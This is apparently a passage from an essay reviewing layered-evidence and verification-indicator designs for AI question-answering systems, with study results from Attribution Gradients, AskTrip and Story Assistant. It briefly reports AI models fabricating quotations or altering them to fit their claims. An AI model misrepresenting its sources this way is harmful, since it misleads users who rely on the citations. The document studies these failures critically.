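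The drop in similarity may also matter less than it seems. Yeginbergen and colleagues warn that the model writes the claim and the quotation together, which probably makes them more alike whether or not the source supports the claim. If a model alters a quotation to fit its claim, replacing it with the source's exact words will lower the similarity score but give the user better evidence.

Missing documents are a more serious problem for layered evidence, because users can't open what the system left out. On the biomedical questions, 81.8% of citations went to the first two of the five documents supplied, so a reader could open every layer and still miss evidence in the other three. Strict quoting rules can also leave users with no answer. On the general questions, the versions that enforced exact quotation failed in about 40% of cases, even after several attempts, and then declined to answer.

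### Opening the evidence in steps

Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, describe the most developed layered design. They first released the work in 2025. Their prototype adds several layers to the cited answers of OpenSciLM, a system that answers scientific questions from research papers:

1. The user clicks on a sentence, and the system splits it into separate claims.
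2. The user chooses a claim and sees bars that count the excerpts for and against it. The bars also separate a paper's own findings from its reports of other papers' findings.
3. The user opens a bar to read the excerpts.
4. A button opens the paper at the highlighted excerpt, beside a short explanation of how it bears on the claim.
5. If the excerpt cites another paper, the user can open excerpts from that paper too.

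The excerpts come from all the papers cited in the answer, not just those cited for the chosen sentence. A user can therefore find contrary evidence that is missing from the original citation, which could help with one-sided references like the aspartame quotation.

Fifteen graduate and medical students tried both the system and a chatbot loaded with the same papers. With each, they had ten minutes to review the evidence for one claim, such as whether ChatGPT makes people's ideas less diverse. Then they rewrote the claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A doctoral student who didn't know which tool they had used graded the rewritten claims.

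| | Layered evidence | Chatbot with the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade for the rewritten claim | 4.00 | 2.87 |
| Specific evidence | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| Factual correctness | 4.13 | 3.07 |
| Amount of evidence | 3.33 | 2.60 |
| Evidence correctly recognised afterwards | 51.3% | 17.3% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for amount of evidence. The researchers chose the recognition test's items from the layered system's evidence list, which favoured that system, so the grades are better evidence. Eight of the rewritten claims included evidence on both sides, and participants wrote six of them after using the layered system. One participant felt that scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement".

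The experiment shows that people willing to spend ten minutes on one claim can learn more with the layers. In that time, participants using the layers opened a median of 20 excerpts in their sources. The experiment doesn't show that layers make checking faster, because everyone had the same ten minutes.

The design takes about three clicks to reach the first excerpt, which is a lot for everyday users, who seldom click at all. A version for them should probably show the best excerpt immediately and keep the counts and categories for people who want more detail.

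The prototype also mislabels some evidence. A human judge checked 113 of its excerpts and agreed with the system's labels for all the contradicting excerpts but only 73.5% of the supporting ones. Most of the other supporting excerpts were on topic but contained no specific evidence. Only 36.4% of the excerpts labelled as a paper's own supporting evidence contained original data or results. A bar that counts ten supporting findings could therefore include several that don't support the claim, and the count may impress users who never open the bar.

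The software is also too slow for a live search engine, and the researchers had to find some of the papers by hand. The software searches only papers the answer already cites, so it can't correct a biased choice of sources. Kambhamettu and colleagues tested the design as a whole, so it's unclear whether one part, such as sorting evidence for and against, produced most of the benefit.

### Standard and detailed answers

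Trip Database, a search engine for medical evidence, layers the answers in its question-answering service, AskTrip. The service offers a standard answer for quick decisions and a detailed one with more on the evidence, safety and gaps in research. According to Trip Database (2026), about a third of users had asked for longer, more detailed answers, while others wanted a short summary.

The detailed answer can be 1.5 to 3 times as long as the standard one. The company's examples include treatments for migraine and for Dravet syndrome, a rare form of epilepsy. In these examples, both versions usually reached the same conclusion. For Dravet syndrome, the standard answer describes how doctors usually treat it, and the detailed answer adds that few studies have compared the treatments directly.

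Trip Database regards a change of conclusion between the two versions as a useful sign that the evidence is fragile. But someone who reads only the standard answer won't see the change, so the system would have to compare the two versions itself and add a warning to the standard answer.

Trip Database's *AskTrip Phase Two Testing* (2026) reports that testers praised the two formats and found the detailed one more complete but still manageable. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include the number of testers or any measure of how quickly or accurately they checked anything.

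Unlike the others, these layers lengthen the answer as well as the references. A model writes the detailed answer, so every extra sentence is another statement to check. The earlier experiments that compared retrieved passages with explanations give some reason to prefer source text in the deeper layers. One AskTrip user seems to have wanted this, and asked for supporting quotations on the timing of intravenous iron.

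### Does a verification signal prompt checking or replace it?

A system can also check its own quotations and show the result. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this idea with 26 professionals who write or produce stories about climate change. The researchers' program, Story Assistant, quotes from 162 research documents. It compares each quotation with the source document and underlines it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking the underlined words opens the document at the quotation.

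Each participant spent 20 minutes editing with this version and 20 minutes with a plain version that had only numbered citations.

| Average per person | Plain version | Coloured underlines |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers over citations or underlined quotations | 3.46 | 21.35 |
| Sources opened | 1.77 | 2.58 |
| Sources opened for less than 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.58 | 5.11 |
| Information overload (1–7) | 2.15 | 2.88 |

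The sixfold rise in hovers is limited evidence that the colours prompted checking, because 525 of the 555 hovers were over underlined quotations, which didn't respond to the cursor in the plain version. Hovers over the numbered citations fell from about 3.5 per person to 1.2. Some of the new hovers may also have been accidental, since a cursor is more likely to cross a long quotation than a small citation number.

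The comparison between colours is more convincing. People who hovered over both weaker and strong matches did so an average of 3.24 times per weaker match and 0.86 times per strong one. The colours evidently drew attention to doubtful quotations. Participants also made more brief visits to sources, but the increase in total visits could easily be due to chance.

The signal therefore probably prompted people to look when it was yellow or red and gave them a reason not to when it was green. One participant said that seeing a score of 100% increased their trust.

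Having software do a check for the user isn't always harmful, because software can compare a quotation with a document faster and more reliably than a person can. Of the 1,340 quotations in the study, the software marked 84 as partial or weak matches. The researchers reviewed these and found that 79 were wrong: 37 were fabricated, 36 came from somewhere other than the cited source, and 6 were paraphrases. A user who checked only these 84 would have done about 6% of the work of checking every quotation, and would have found a real problem in nearly every one.

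However, Xu and colleagues did not review the 1,256 green quotations, so nobody knows how many errors the program missed. Green also covers inexact matches, and a quotation missing the word "not" could still share nearly all its words with the source. The researchers also did not measure whether participants noticed false quotations. A bigger problem is that a green underline shows only that the words match the document, not whether they support the claim or whether the next sentence limits it.

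Users can easily read more into a signal than it means. In *Trip or AskTrip?*, a collection of posts on AskTrip's company blog, jrbtrip describes a clinician who asked the tool about radiation therapy for osteoarthritis. AskTrip gave a cautious answer that the evidence was limited, and showed a green box labelled "Good" beside it. The clinician and a medical student at first took the green to mean that the answer favoured the treatment, but it indicated confidence in the cautious answer.

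Trip Database rates the strength of the evidence and the quality of the answer in AskTrip on separate scales from 1 to 3. For a question about whether a salicylic acid ointment is the same as petroleum jelly, the evidence scored 1 because there was almost no direct research, while the answer scored 3 for explaining the difference honestly. A single colour could not show both scores, and the clinician's mistake suggests that users also need to see at a glance which score a colour refers to.

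The experiment by Warren and colleagues shows how much a confidence label can affect people's judgement when they don't check. People rated answers labelled as high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those labelled as low-confidence 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62. The researchers had assigned the labels without regard to whether the answers were right, so an uninformative label affected the ratings as much as correctness did.

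The type of indicator no longer affected trust once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, but users of real systems often never find out. An indicator should therefore state exactly what the software tested. For example, "These words appear in the source" is safer than "verified".

### What the first layer must contain

All these designs can fail if the first layer leaves out a condition. In an example based on an AskTrip answer that jrbtrip describes, a doctor asks whether people over 65 with iron deficiency should get oral or intravenous iron. The system answers that oral iron is the usual first treatment. The doctor's patient is 78 and has taken iron tablets for two months without improvement. The wording of the source below is invented.

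| Layer | What the doctor sees | What the doctor may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One-line quotation | "Oral iron is the usual first treatment for iron deficiency in older adults." | Continue the tablets |
| Quotation with its condition | The same sentence, then: "Intravenous iron may be better if the patient cannot tolerate tablets, has not responded to them or needs rapid correction." | Consider intravenous iron, since the tablets haven't worked |
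| Source, opened at the passage | Both sentences, and a later warning that much of the research comes from settings such as surgery | Consider intravenous iron, but with less certainty that the research applies to a patient living at home |

The one-line quotation would pass every test so far because it is exact, supports the answer and takes a few seconds to check. Story Assistant would therefore underline it in green. The word "usual" implies that there are exceptions, but the quotation doesn't show that this patient is one, so the doctor could check the evidence and still choose the wrong treatment.

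The condition belongs in the first layer because it changes what some readers should do. The warning about surgical settings mostly changes how certain they should be, so it can wait in a deeper layer. Whether a particular condition is worth the space depends on a trade-off similar to the one for checking. It should go in the first layer if:

share of readers it affects × share who wouldn't open the next layer × loss avoided > extra reading time

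Suppose the condition applies to 20% of readers' patients, 90% of readers never open the next layer, and the extra sentence takes 5 seconds to read. If everyone who sees the condition follows it, showing it is worthwhile when the harm from a wrong decision is as bad as losing more than about 28 seconds (5 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9)). Two more months of the wrong treatment is far worse than that. If the condition applied to only one patient in 10,000, the harm would have to be as bad as losing more than about 15 hours, so the sentence would still be worth including to prevent a life-threatening reaction, but not a mild rash.

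The first layer must therefore contain the words that support the statement, enough context to show who or what they are about, and every condition that passes the test above. Trial sizes, methods and further studies that agree can usually go in deeper layers.

Some drugs have dozens of conditions that would each pass the test, and showing them all would make the first layer too long to read. In that case, the system should name the groups affected, for example "different advice if you are pregnant, have kidney disease or take blood thinners", so that those readers know to open the next layer. A general warning that exceptions may apply wouldn't help, because it is true of almost every medical claim and gives no reader a particular reason to click.

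Finding the conditions automatically is difficult. An easy first step would be to add the neighbouring sentence. This would work in the iron example and fits Slobodkin and colleagues' finding that missing details are often close by, but it would miss a condition ten pages later. A more thorough method would be to have a model advise several imaginary patients, first from the quotation alone and then from the whole source. If the advice for any patient changed, the quotation would be missing something. This could catch distant conditions, but it would take more computing time, and the model could still overlook a condition.

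The condition should also appear in the answer itself, since many users read nothing else. If the answer is that oral iron is the usual first treatment unless the patient can't tolerate it, hasn't responded to it or needs rapid correction, the one-line quotation supports only part of it. An ordinary automatic test of support could then also detect that the reference is incomplete and add the missing sentence before the doctor sees it.
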